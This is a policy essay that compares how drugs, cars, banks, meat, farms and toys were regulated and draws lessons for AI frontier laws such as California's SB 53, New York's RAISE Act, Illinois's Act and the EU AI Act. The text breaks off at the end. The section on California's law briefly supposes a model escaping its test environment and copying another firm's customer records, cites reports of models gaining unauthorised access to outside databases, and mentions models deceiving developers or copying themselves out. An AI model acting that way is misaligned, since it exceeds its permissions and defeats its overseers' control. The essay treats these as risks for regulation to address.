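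Defenders of the law replied that counting new drugs gives a useless drug the same weight as a cure. A review by the National Academy of Sciences had found that many drugs from before 1962 lacked good evidence for at least some of their claims, which suggests that some of the drugs lost after the law would have had little value. Other economists compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Research productivity fell there too, but by less, so the law probably caused only part of the American decline. A 1977 essay carried by the Cato Institute describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave such studies. It points out that the dispute is partly about values, since someone has to weigh the harm from bad drugs against the harm from going without good ones.

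People still disagree about the 1962 drug law. Hooper and Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that it would have done little to prevent the thalidomide tragedy and has led to deaths ever since by reducing the number of good drugs. They have a point about thalidomide, because an FDA reviewer had already used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* examines two recent cases in which the government eased its requirements. After 2017, lower barriers for generic medicines brought more manufacturers into the market and reduced prices for patients. This discouraged some innovation, but Mulligan estimates that consumers gained more than they lost. Mulligan also finds very large net benefits from faster vaccine approval in 2020.

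These studies are decent evidence that approval before sale can be costly, especially when the applicant must prove that a product works. They offer little evidence against a lighter duty to test for safety and tell the government, because that duty already existed in Peltzman's "before" period. Nearly all the AI proposals for a floor would regulate safety and leave customers to decide whether the product is any good.

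### Cars and the label on the door

Deaths of people in cars and light trucks rose from 28,183 in 1960 to 39,130 in 1966, according to Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. Meanwhile, Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had persuaded many people that car makers were partly to blame. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the government to set standards that were practicable, met the need for safety and were "stated in objective terms". A frontal crash standard, for example, sets the speed of the test and limits the forces on the dummies. The Act also barred states from setting different standards on the same matter. In preemption law, the federal standards were therefore a ceiling on what states could require, although makers could always exceed them.

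Car makers certify their own cars, and no official has to approve them. The maker tests a new car, or relies on other engineering work, and attaches a label certifying that it complies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars from dealers and tests them, and it can order a recall. Every maker has to certify, however small. But a firm that builds no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can ask for a temporary exemption from a standard if complying would cause it substantial economic hardship. It has to show that it has tried in good faith to comply, and the exemption expires after at most three years unless the agency renews it. A small car maker therefore has to keep justifying its exemption, unlike a commuter airline, which could stay in its lighter tier for as long as its aircraft stayed small.

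The standards made cars more expensive, but not by much. According to *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), the average 2019 car had $2,428 worth of safety equipment beyond what every car had in 1965, and $1,604 of this was due to the standards. The cost of meeting existing standards also tends to fall as carmakers learn. The cost due to the standards fell from $985 per car in 1997 to $871 in 2003, in constant dollars.

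Carmakers can also compete on safety above the floor because buyers can compare crash ratings. The government began publishing comparative test results in the late 1970s. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, started its own crash tests in 1995 to encourage designs that exceed the federal standards. This is close to Ronnen's model, in which buyers can tell good products from bad ones, but car buyers needed extensive crash testing to be able to do so.

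### How many lives did the car standards save?

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. Kahane explains the method with an example. Suppose that 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Studies of real crashes show that air bags cut the risk of death for belted drivers in such crashes by 25.3%, so without air bags 510 would have died. Belts cut the risk by 42%, so without belts as well 879 would have died. The steering column cut it by 12.1%, so without any of the three 1,000 would have died. The three technologies therefore saved 619 lives.

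The agency's headline number counts lives saved by all the equipment, whether the law required it or makers fitted it voluntarily. Simons and colleagues separate the two by looking at how many vehicles already had a technology just before the government proposed to require it. If 30% had it then and all of them had it two years later, they count 30% as voluntary from then on and 70% as due to the standard. Their yearly figures add up to about 552,000 lives saved by the standards and 309,000 by voluntarily fitted equipment.

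Even the 552,000 could be too high, because without a law the 30% might have grown as customers asked for the equipment. Simons and colleagues add that it could also be too low, because some of the early voluntary equipment may not have met the final standard, in which case the standard deserves more of the credit. In an article for the news service FairWarning, Jensen reports a far larger estimate by the epidemiologist Leon Robertson, of 5.8 million deaths prevented from 1968 to 2015. Jensen notes that this figure includes the effects of seat belt and drunk driving enforcement as well as vehicle design. It also rests on the strong assumption that annual deaths would otherwise have climbed into the hundreds of thousands.

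The case for the standards doesn't depend on the exact number. Simons and colleagues put the total cost of the equipment, voluntary and required, at just over $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion. The benefits are still $3.7 trillion if they count only avoided costs such as medical bills and lost work, and not the value of life and health in themselves. But the rules for car makers worked better alongside rules for drivers. Kahane estimates that the number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,265 in 1988, mainly because states began requiring people to wear the belts their cars already had. An estimated 36,640 people still died on the roads in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

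### Who checks, and against what?

Prior approval and self-certification differ in who has to be satisfied before a product goes on sale. A performance standard names a result and leaves the design to the maker, so it can be combined with either, although people often discuss the three as alternatives. Car rules combine performance standards with self-certification, and the newer rules for small aircraft combine them with prior approval.

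| | Who must be satisfied before sale | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The FDA | Safety and effectiveness in trials of that drug |
| Small aircraft before 2017 | The FAA | Compliance with many detailed design rules |
| Small aircraft since 2017 | The FAA | A stated result, by any method the FAA accepts |
| Cars | The maker | A stated result, usually on a published test |

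Self-certification is the cheapest of these for a small firm, but it also most needs a well-understood hazard. The maker must be able to tell whether it complies, and the government must be able to prove it when the maker doesn't. Crash tests allow this because thousands of people die in crashes every year, so researchers can check whether cars that do well in the tests also have lower death rates. They can also measure effects such as the steering column's 12% reduction in deaths in head-on crashes. An AI developer could certify that it had tested whether its model helps people make pathogens, but nobody can say how much a good result lowers the chance of an attack, if at all.

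Self-certification also relies on being able to correct mistakes after the sale. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

Prior approval requires less knowledge in advance. The FDA doesn't know how a new molecule might hurt people, so it requires a trial to find out. But the trial has to resemble later use. A drug has a stated purpose, its chemistry stays the same after approval, and most of its effects on patients appear within months or years. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, other firms can modify it, and nobody can run a controlled trial of a catastrophe. An AI agency with the FDA's powers would have much weaker evidence for its decisions. If it responded by asking for more and more tests, the delays that Peltzman worried about could be worse than they were for drugs.

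Aviation started in 1926 with the parts of these systems that depend least on understanding the hazard, such as a register of who is operating what and a duty to investigate accidents. California's requirement to report critical safety incidents is similar. The Department of Commerce investigated accidents that its own work might have helped to cause, a mistake that an AI law could avoid. Downs notes that this conflict of interest eventually led to the creation of an independent investigator.

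## How did banking, food and toy rules treat small firms?

Legislatures and regulators can lighten the burden on small firms by giving them more time to comply, accepting simpler proof of compliance, charging them lower fees, or exempting them. American regulators combined a common minimum with this kind of relief in banking, food and toys. The toy-testing law and the 1996 meat safety rules covered even firms of one or two people, as an AI law for all developers would. The international capital rule for banks covered only those that did business across borders, so it is closer to a law for frontier developers.

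### The 8% rule

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that it doesn't have to pay back, mostly shareholders' money and past profits. When borrowers default, the loss comes out of capital first, so depositors are safe as long as the capital lasts. But a lower capital requirement lets a bank lend more with the same capital. Suppose two banks in different countries each have $8 million of capital. If the first country requires capital equal to 8% of loans and the second requires 4%, the first bank can lend $100 million and the second $200 million. The stricter rule puts the first country's banks at a disadvantage, which gives that country a reason to relax it, much as a developer has a reason to skip safety tests when a rival does.

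In 1988, supervisors from twelve countries agreed on a common minimum for bank capital. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) gives two aims for it, a sounder banking system and a reduction in "an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks". Banks welcomed the general idea and wanted countries to apply it as uniformly as possible. By the end of 1992, each international bank needed capital of at least 8% of its assets, with safer assets counting for less. At least half of that capital had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves.

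A made-up bank with $100 million in assets shows how the weights work.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $20 million | 0% | $0 |
| Short-term loans to other banks | $10 million | 20% | $2 million |
| Home mortgages | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
| Business loans | $30 million | 100% | $30 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $52 million |

The bank needs capital equal to 8% of its $52 million in weighted assets, or $4.16 million. If it sold its government bonds and lent the money to businesses, its weighted assets would rise to $72 million and it would need $5.76 million.

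The agreement let each country set stricter rules, so it was a floor in the preemption-law sense. It applied to internationally active banks, while the European Community was preparing a similar rule for banks in general.

The weights mainly reflected the risk that a borrower wouldn't repay. But even a bond from a government that is certain to pay can lose value when interest rates rise. The committee left that risk to national supervisors and further study, and 35 years later losses of this kind helped bring down a large bank in California.

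### A simpler test for small banks

Weighting every asset by risk is a lot of work for a bank with a small staff. Since 2020, American banks with less than $10 billion in assets have been able to skip it if they do little trading and have few commitments off their balance sheets. Instead, they divide their core capital by their total assets. If this ratio is high enough, regulators treat them as meeting all the capital requirements. The three federal bank regulators' *Regulatory Capital Rule* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2026) lowered the required ratio from 9% to 8%, starting in July 2026.

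The simpler test is usually stricter. The bank in the table would need more than $8 million of core capital to pass it. Under the ordinary American rules, the same bank could count as well capitalised with a little over $5 million, if regulators still used the 1988 weights. A small bank that uses the simpler test therefore does less paperwork but usually holds more capital to protect its depositors.

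In mid-2025, 84% of community banks qualified for the simpler test, but only 48% of those used it. About half of the qualifying banks with under $1 billion in assets used it, compared with a quarter of the larger ones. One deterrent was that a bank that fell below the required ratio had only six months to recover or set up the full calculation. Regulators have now extended this to a year, as long as the ratio stays above 7%.

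### Silicon Valley Bank

The 2018 law that created the simpler test also eased rules for much bigger banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had required extra safeguards, such as stress tests, at banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The 2018 law raised this threshold to $250 billion but allowed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep the safeguards for banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories and eased the requirements for those in the lower categories.

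Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology firms, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of its 2023 review, the bank faced no heightened standards during this growth. Then interest rates rose and its bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it was selling securities and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

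The capital minimum didn't reveal the problem, because the bank exceeded it every year from 2017 to 2022. The lighter rules let the bank ignore paper losses on some of its bonds, which made its margin above the minimum look larger. Counting those losses would have lowered its main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%, still above the minimum.

A rule on liquid assets might have helped more. Without the changes that began in 2018, the bank would have needed enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve calculated that the bank would have been about $8 billion short in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023. A version of the rule set at 70% of the full requirement was due to apply later in 2023, and the bank would have passed it ten days before closing.

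In its review, the Federal Reserve concluded that the changes had created a "weaker regulatory framework" for banks of this kind, but said that stricter rules "may not have prevented" the failure. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objects that the review blames the 2018 reform instead of inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that the main remedy was to focus bank examiners on core financial risks, not simply to add rules. The review partly supports this, since examiners had rated the bank's management satisfactory through 2021 despite repeatedly noting weaknesses in how it handled risk.

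An extra $14 billion in liquid assets wouldn't have lasted long against withdrawals on this scale. But by the full measure, the bank was below the requirement at the end of every month from March 2022. The old rules would have made it publish the figure each quarter, and a year's warning might have helped more than the extra assets.

The rules gave the bank a long transition after it crossed $100 billion, so its first stress test by supervisors was not due until 2024. A fast-growing firm can reach a dangerous size, and fail, before the duties meant for that size begin, so AI laws need short transitions after a developer crosses a threshold. The bank also failed its own liquidity tests and changed its assumptions in ways that made its risks look smaller. AI developers who write their own safety frameworks could change their assumptions in the same way.

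### More time for small meat plants

American meat inspectors used to look mainly for visible signs of disease, so they could miss Salmonella. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) told every plant to write a hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) plan. To do this, a plant works out where germs could enter or survive in its process and sets a limit at each of those points, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then has to check that each limit is met and record the results.

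*The Real Economic Effects of a Major Food Safety Regulation* (Muth, 2002) sets out the timetable. All plants had to adopt sanitation procedures and test carcasses for E. coli from January 1997. The plans and Salmonella tests, which were harder, began in January 1998 for plants with more than 500 employees, in January 1999 for those with 10 to 500, and in January 2000 for those with fewer than 10 employees or less than $2.5 million in sales. The smallest plants therefore had two more years than the largest to meet the harder requirements, but no extra time for basic sanitation and E. coli testing.

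The department argued that the extra time would cancel out any cost disadvantage for small plants. Hooker, Nayga and Siebert (2002), in *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit*, tested this with a 1999 survey of 71 small meat processors in Texas. On average, the firms put the cost at just under 5 cents per pound of meat, more than fifteen times the department's forecast. The very small plants reported higher costs even after the researchers adjusted for scale. About 27% of the firms expected to drop products, which is plausible because different products can need separate plans. However, most of these firms hadn't reached their deadline, so their answers were forecasts, and owners who dislike a new rule may guess high.

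A later national survey, *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (Ollinger, Moore and Chandran, 2004), also found that the official forecast was far too low. Plants had spent about $380 million a year from 1996 to 2000, plus $570 million on long-term investments. The department had expected less than $50 million a year, partly because it left out the cost of hiring workers. Costs rose by an average of only about a third of a cent per pound for beef and poultry slaughter, but the increase could be 2 or 3 cents for the specialised products that small plants tend to make. The rule still looked worthwhile overall, since an earlier study had estimated that the new practices would save $1.9 billion a year in health costs.

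The industry also invested $360 million in food safety that the rule didn't require. Restaurant chains and other big buyers can reward a plant for going beyond the minimum because they can test meat and inspect their suppliers, which shoppers can't do. This fits the earlier point that firms compete to exceed a minimum standard only where customers can see the difference.

Economists disagree about how much food-safety costs favour large plants. *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation* (2009) found that the meat rule favoured large, specialised plants over small, diversified ones. It also found that, except in chicken slaughter, government-prescribed tasks cost 160–500% more than letting plants choose how to meet a standard. An earlier study by the USDA Economic Research Service found that sanitation and process control made up about the same share of costs at large and small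 plants, but it covered the years before the rule.

### Did the meat rule close small plants?

Some small slaughterhouses probably closed, or closed earlier, because of the rule. *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations* (Muth, Karns and colleagues, 2002) counted the plants that shut or stopped slaughtering. Among very small plants, 12.5% did so between 1993 and 1996, and 19.9% between 1996 and early 2000. The share rose only from 16.4% to 17.0% among small plants and fell from 3.4% to 1.6% among large ones.

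These figures overstate the increase because the second period was longer. If the periods are counted as three and four years, the closure rate for very small plants rose from about 4.2% to 5% a year. New very small plants were also opening faster, probably because the economy was strong. The researchers found that small and very small plants were much more likely to close than large ones during the rollout, even after accounting for factors such as age and local competition. But small plants had also closed more often before the rule, so that gap doesn't measure the rule's effect.

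In a follow-up, *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation* (2007), Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns compared plant closures before, during and after the rollout. Small and very small meat plants were more likely to close during the rollout than before it, and less likely afterwards, as one would expect if the rule mostly made struggling plants close sooner. But the rule had little effect on small poultry plants during the rollout, though it may have had some later. Muth found that the total number of meat and poultry plants stayed fairly stable.

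Muth's interviews help explain how most small plants survived. Large plants bought steam pasteurisers and hired staff to monitor the process. A small plant typically gave an existing worker another hour or two of duties each day, and one manager of a very small plant put the cost of minor equipment at $1,500. Because each plant wrote its own plan, the burden was somewhat lighter for smaller plants. It's less clear that safety improved as much at the smallest plants, since they also read the rule as requiring fewer changes.

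### Small farms and the spinach outbreak

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 strengthened federal oversight of farms and food makers, but an amendment by Senator Jon Tester of Montana exempted many small farms from the new requirements rather than just giving them more time to comply. State and local authorities would still oversee them. According to Perishable News' *Small Farms Would Be Exempt From Food-Safety Regs*, the exemption covered farms with less than $500,000 in annual revenue that sold directly to consumers, restaurants or shops in their own state or within 275 miles. Small food manufacturers could also qualify, but they needed either a hazard plan or evidence that they followed state and local food safety law, according to Meat+Poultry's *Smaller does not mean safer*.

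Larger producers objected that farms of any size can spread germs. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association's *Food Safety Knows No Size* (2010) argued that exemptions based on size or distance don't make food safer. Some farmers agreed, including one in Minnesota interviewed in MPR News' *Food safety bill passes with exemption for small farms* (2010). The critics' best example was a 2006 E. coli outbreak that made 205 people ill in 26 states and killed three. Food Safety News' *What's Wrong with the Tester Amendments* (2010) traces it to spinach from one field on a 50-acre farm.

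Defenders of small farms thought this example was unfair. One pointed out in Grist's *Does the food safety bill give the FDA too much power?* (2010) that the farm grew a single crop and harvested it by machine. A central plant then mixed its spinach with other farms' crops, bagged it and shipped it around the country. A farm that sold this way probably couldn't have used Tester's exemption, however small.

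The critics are right that contaminated spinach is just as dangerous from a market stall as from a supermarket. But fewer people will eat the stall's spinach, as the defenders say, and those who do will probably remember where they bought it. The limits on distance and direct selling therefore keep an outbreak small but don't make the food itself safer. A startup's AI model has no natural equivalent of the 275-mile limit, since people all over the world can download it on the day of its release.

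The exemption also became narrower as Congress debated it. In Food Safety News' *NSAC Defends Small Farm Food Safety Exemptions*, a coalition of small-farm groups defends a version that allowed sales within 400 miles, describing its terms as "size-appropriate alternatives" to the main requirements. Many food safety groups accepted the amendment once Congress had narrowed it and let the Food and Drug Administration withdraw the exemption from a farm involved in an outbreak, although people would already be ill by then.

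### Toys and the small workshop

After a wave of recalls over lead paint, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. It required makers and importers of children's products to have them tested by an outside laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts, and to certify that they met the safety rules.

Testing is hard on small workshops because its cost depends on the design, not on how many copies the maker sells. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests for a wooden train cost $1,000. A factory that makes 100,000 trains pays one cent per train, while a workshop that makes 50 pays $20 per train. A craftsman with ten different toys may have to pay for ten sets of tests.

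The CPSC first delayed enforcing the testing and certification requirements until the end of 2011, Richardson reported in a trade magazine. In 2011, Congress also added relief for "small batch" manufacturers. To qualify, a firm could have no more than $1 million in annual revenue from consumer products, and the relief covered only products it had made in batches totaling no more than 7,500 units the previous year. The revenue limit has since risen to $1,480,296, according to CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturer's Registry Information*, and firms have to register again every year.

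CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party Testing* explains that the relief depends on the hazard. For lead in paint, small parts, pacifiers, cribs and a few other things, even the smallest workshop must use an accepted laboratory. For other requirements, it can test the product itself, use a different laboratory or rely on a supplier's written assurance. If none of these provides evidence, it must use an accepted laboratory.

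A workshop that makes a painted train with plastic wheels for toddlers has to have a laboratory test the paint for lead and check whether any small parts come off. For phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, a letter from the wheel supplier may be enough. The workshop then issues the same kind of certificate as a large factory, and the train has to meet all the same safety rules, since the CPSC says the relief is "not an exemption to any applicable requirements".

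A small importer can't use the relief to bring in toys from a large foreign factory, and the CPSC can end the relief for a particular requirement if protecting the public requires full testing. The lighter list doesn't always reflect how serious a hazard is, since it includes bicycle helmets even though a child could die wearing a weak one.

### Which relief kept the safety duty?

These industries offer little evidence on lower fees. A good example from drug regulation is the Food and Drug Administration's fee waiver for a small company's first drug application.

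| Relief | Example | What the small firm still owed |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Very small meat plants | The same kind of plan, two years after the largest plants |
| Simpler proof | Small-batch toys | The same safety rules and certificate |
| Simpler proof | Community banks | Usually more capital than under the full calculation |
| Lower fees | A small firm's first new drug | The same trials |
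| Full exemption | Small farms that sell locally | State and local rules, but not the new federal ones |

Lower fees and simpler proof of compliance left small firms' duties in place. Lower fees are the safest kind of relief for the public, but they don't help much when the required work is expensive, as drug trials are. Extra time also preserved the duty, but in 1999 customers of very small meat plants had less protection than customers of large ones. Only the farm exemption removed the new duty entirely, though the older federal ban on selling contaminated food still applied. The changes after 2018 removed some of Silicon Valley Bank's duties and delayed others.

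Simpler proof is also less reliable, because a supplier's letter is weaker evidence than a laboratory test. A workshop with the same duty as a factory can therefore be more likely to break it without knowing. Bank regulators compensated for cruder measurement by requiring more capital, and Congress kept laboratory tests for the toy hazards that worried it most.

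## What do AI laws already require, and of whom?

American lawmakers have mostly given small AI developers a full exemption. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require nothing of a developer whose models were all trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. Their heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed that threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The European Union's AI Act starts covering general models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of that threshold. The table covers the duties on developers of general models that were in force or enacted by December 2026.

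| Law and developers covered | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, above 10^26 operations | Basic facts about each model, incident reports within 15 days | None in the Act | January 2026 |
| California SB 53, also above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, same two tiers | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million (large developers) | January 2027 |
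| Illinois SB 315, above 10^26 operations | Basic facts about each model, incident reports within 72 hours | None in the Act | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, also above $500 million in revenue | Registration, safety framework, yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Registration January 2027, the rest January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, from 10^23 operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
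| EU AI Act, from 10^25 operations | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | Same | Same |

The American laws are similar. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the state "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The New Frontier*. Dunne (2026) thinks California, New York and Illinois coordinated on purpose, with California contributing transparency requirements, New York an oversight office and Illinois an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) regards the laws as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models in all three states and everywhere else.

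### What California asks for

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Before releasing a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page anyway. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and how far outsiders took part. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, which could do damage before they are released.

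The safety framework has to address ten topics, but under the text in AGORA it only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. One of the ten is the use of outside assessors. CSIS reads the Act as leaving their use optional, so a developer could presumably explain that it doesn't use any.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model got out of a test environment and copied another company's customer records, but nobody was hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report it to California unless the damage passed a billion dollars or the model had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially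 more likely.

That example is plausible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and it lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The smallest developer that can be liable, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in less than a day. A few weeks' lead over a rival is probably worth far more than that to a frontier laboratory, so a single fine, like the smaller penalty in the earlier two-developer example, would probably not deter it. The law still has some deterrent effect, because a company could commit several violations at once and would dislike the publicity of a lawsuit by the attorney general. I expect the publicity to deter companies more than the fine.

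The Act sets no fine for a frontier developer below the revenue line, because the penalty clause covers only large developers. Such a developer would still break the law by hiding an incident. Its safety staff have some leverage, since the Act protects them if they report a serious danger, and a court can award legal fees to an employee who successfully sues over retaliation.

### What New York and Illinois add

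New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes it as quite similar to California's, except that it requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks. As in California, only large developers need a framework, while every frontier developer must publish a report before releasing a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York's law is weaker than California's in one respect, because lawmakers dropped the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier version. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity because such protections are cheap and give early warning.

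The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

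The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act, including whether it follows its own framework. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that fully follows a weak framework.

The audit duty starts 90 days after a developer qualifies as "large", which depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that passed $500 million during 2028 would therefore become "large" in January 2029, and its audit duty would start around April. Even with this delay, the transition is much faster than the one Silicon Valley Bank had before its first supervisory stress test.

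From January 2027, a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's identity, owners and contacts, and the company pays a share of the cost of running the law. As worded, this is the closest rule in the three states to what Mingdong He calls a ceiling, because the company must file before it may proceed. The rule is mild, and more like the aircraft register of 1926 than drug approval, because the Act gives the agency no general power to refuse a properly completed filing on the grounds that it thinks the model is dangerous.

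The California and Illinois laws also restrict local regulation. California's overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Both states would accept compliance with a suitable federal law in place of their own requirements. California would do so only for incident reporting, while Illinois would do so for its whole Act if the federal law also required independent audits.

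### Europe's lower thresholds

The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The four extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations are broadly worded, so most large developers rely on a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the duties. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance by other means and may face more requests for information.

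The Code is more specific than the American laws in several places:

- Signatories must protect their models at least against outside attackers who don't work for a state and against insiders, a group that includes a model trying to copy itself out.
- They should bring in independent evaluators for a new model, unless it is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. The recommended minimum access is 20 business days.
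- They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

The security rule sets a minimum and lets developers aim higher. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which the American frontier laws do not.

The EU's 2026 revision of the AI Act mostly gave firms with high-risk products more time to comply. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay matters more to a startup selling a hiring tool than to a frontier laboratory. The revision kept the main duties on general-purpose models, along with the training-compute thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 floating-point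 operations.

### Who is over the line?

It is unclear which companies the American laws cover. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they reach effectively every major frontier developer worldwide, because a model only has to be accessible to users in one of the three states. But according to CSIS, the three models that Epoch AI put above 10^26 operations came from only two companies, xAI and OpenAI. Kodama and Chen treat Google and Anthropic as covered too.

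The most likely explanation is that outsiders don't know how much compute the companies used, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish. In 2027, Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a list of the large developers that have registered, which should partly clarify who is covered. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers they cover.

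Legislators struggle to decide which models to cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models. The California legislature chose a narrow one to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

Small developers still have some duties under other laws. A startup can rent a hundred chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and at full speed they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^23 operations in about twelve days. If the startup sells the resulting general-purpose model in Europe, it must provide the documentation and the copyright policy. Firms that fine-tune someone else's model have lighter transparency duties.

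A separate California law requires developers who make generative AI systems publicly available in the state to post documentation about the systems' training data. The legislature's summary of the law, published by CalMatters, mentions no size threshold and includes systems that have been substantially modified. Unlike SB 53, the law therefore seems to cover startups that adapt a larger company's model.

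Other state laws apply based on what a product does. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that states are increasingly regulating how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI, after governors blocked broader attempts to hold developers responsible for bias. A three-person company that makes a companion chatbot for teenagers has more reason to worry about these laws than about SB 53.

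General law comes closest to a minimum that binds every developer. A company of any size can face a claim for deceptive practices if it lies to customers about its product's safety, and a claim for damages if its carelessness injures someone. The California and Illinois frontier laws expressly leave such duties in place. A federal draft that would block state rules on model development would also preserve them, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

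Liability has limits as a minimum safety standard. It usually comes after the harm, the victim has to trace the injury to the developer, and American courts are still working out when software counts as a product. Victims also can't collect more than the company's assets and insurance cover. An uninsured startup with $2 million loses the same $2 million whether its model causes $5 million of damage or $5 billion.

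### Publishing a framework and meeting a standard

The American frontier laws set minimum requirements for disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, report certain incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risk. I don't think these laws set a minimum standard of safety, because none of them specifies a maximum level of risk.

Suppose a developer's framework promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen until the model's safeguards have withstood 100 hours of expert attack. A new model's safeguards fail after 40 hours. If the developer releases it anyway, it has broken its own framework and California can fine it. But the developer could first lower the requirement to 30 hours. SB 53 would then require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the release would be lawful as long as it followed the rest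 of the framework. A rival that had never promised more than 30 hours could have released the same model without breaking that promise, so lawyers at both companies have a reason to prefer vague promises.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues against SB 53 as a national standard mainly because a company could publish a framework amounting to "we do essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. That slightly overstates the problem. The Act defines a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate those risks, so the attorney general could argue that an empty document isn't one. A weak framework would be much harder to challenge.

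The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it, came closer to setting a standard. By the group's account, it required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. "Reasonable" is vague, but a court could have applied it even to a company that had promised very little. The final version follows California's law instead.

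*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a mid-2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that all three leading developers have weakened their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. It adds that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It is debatable whether a particular revision weakened a promise. The legal claim seems right for the three states but too broad if it includes Europe, where developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must mitigate risks and the Code sets at least a minimum for security.

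The group's other objections to SB 53 vary in strength:

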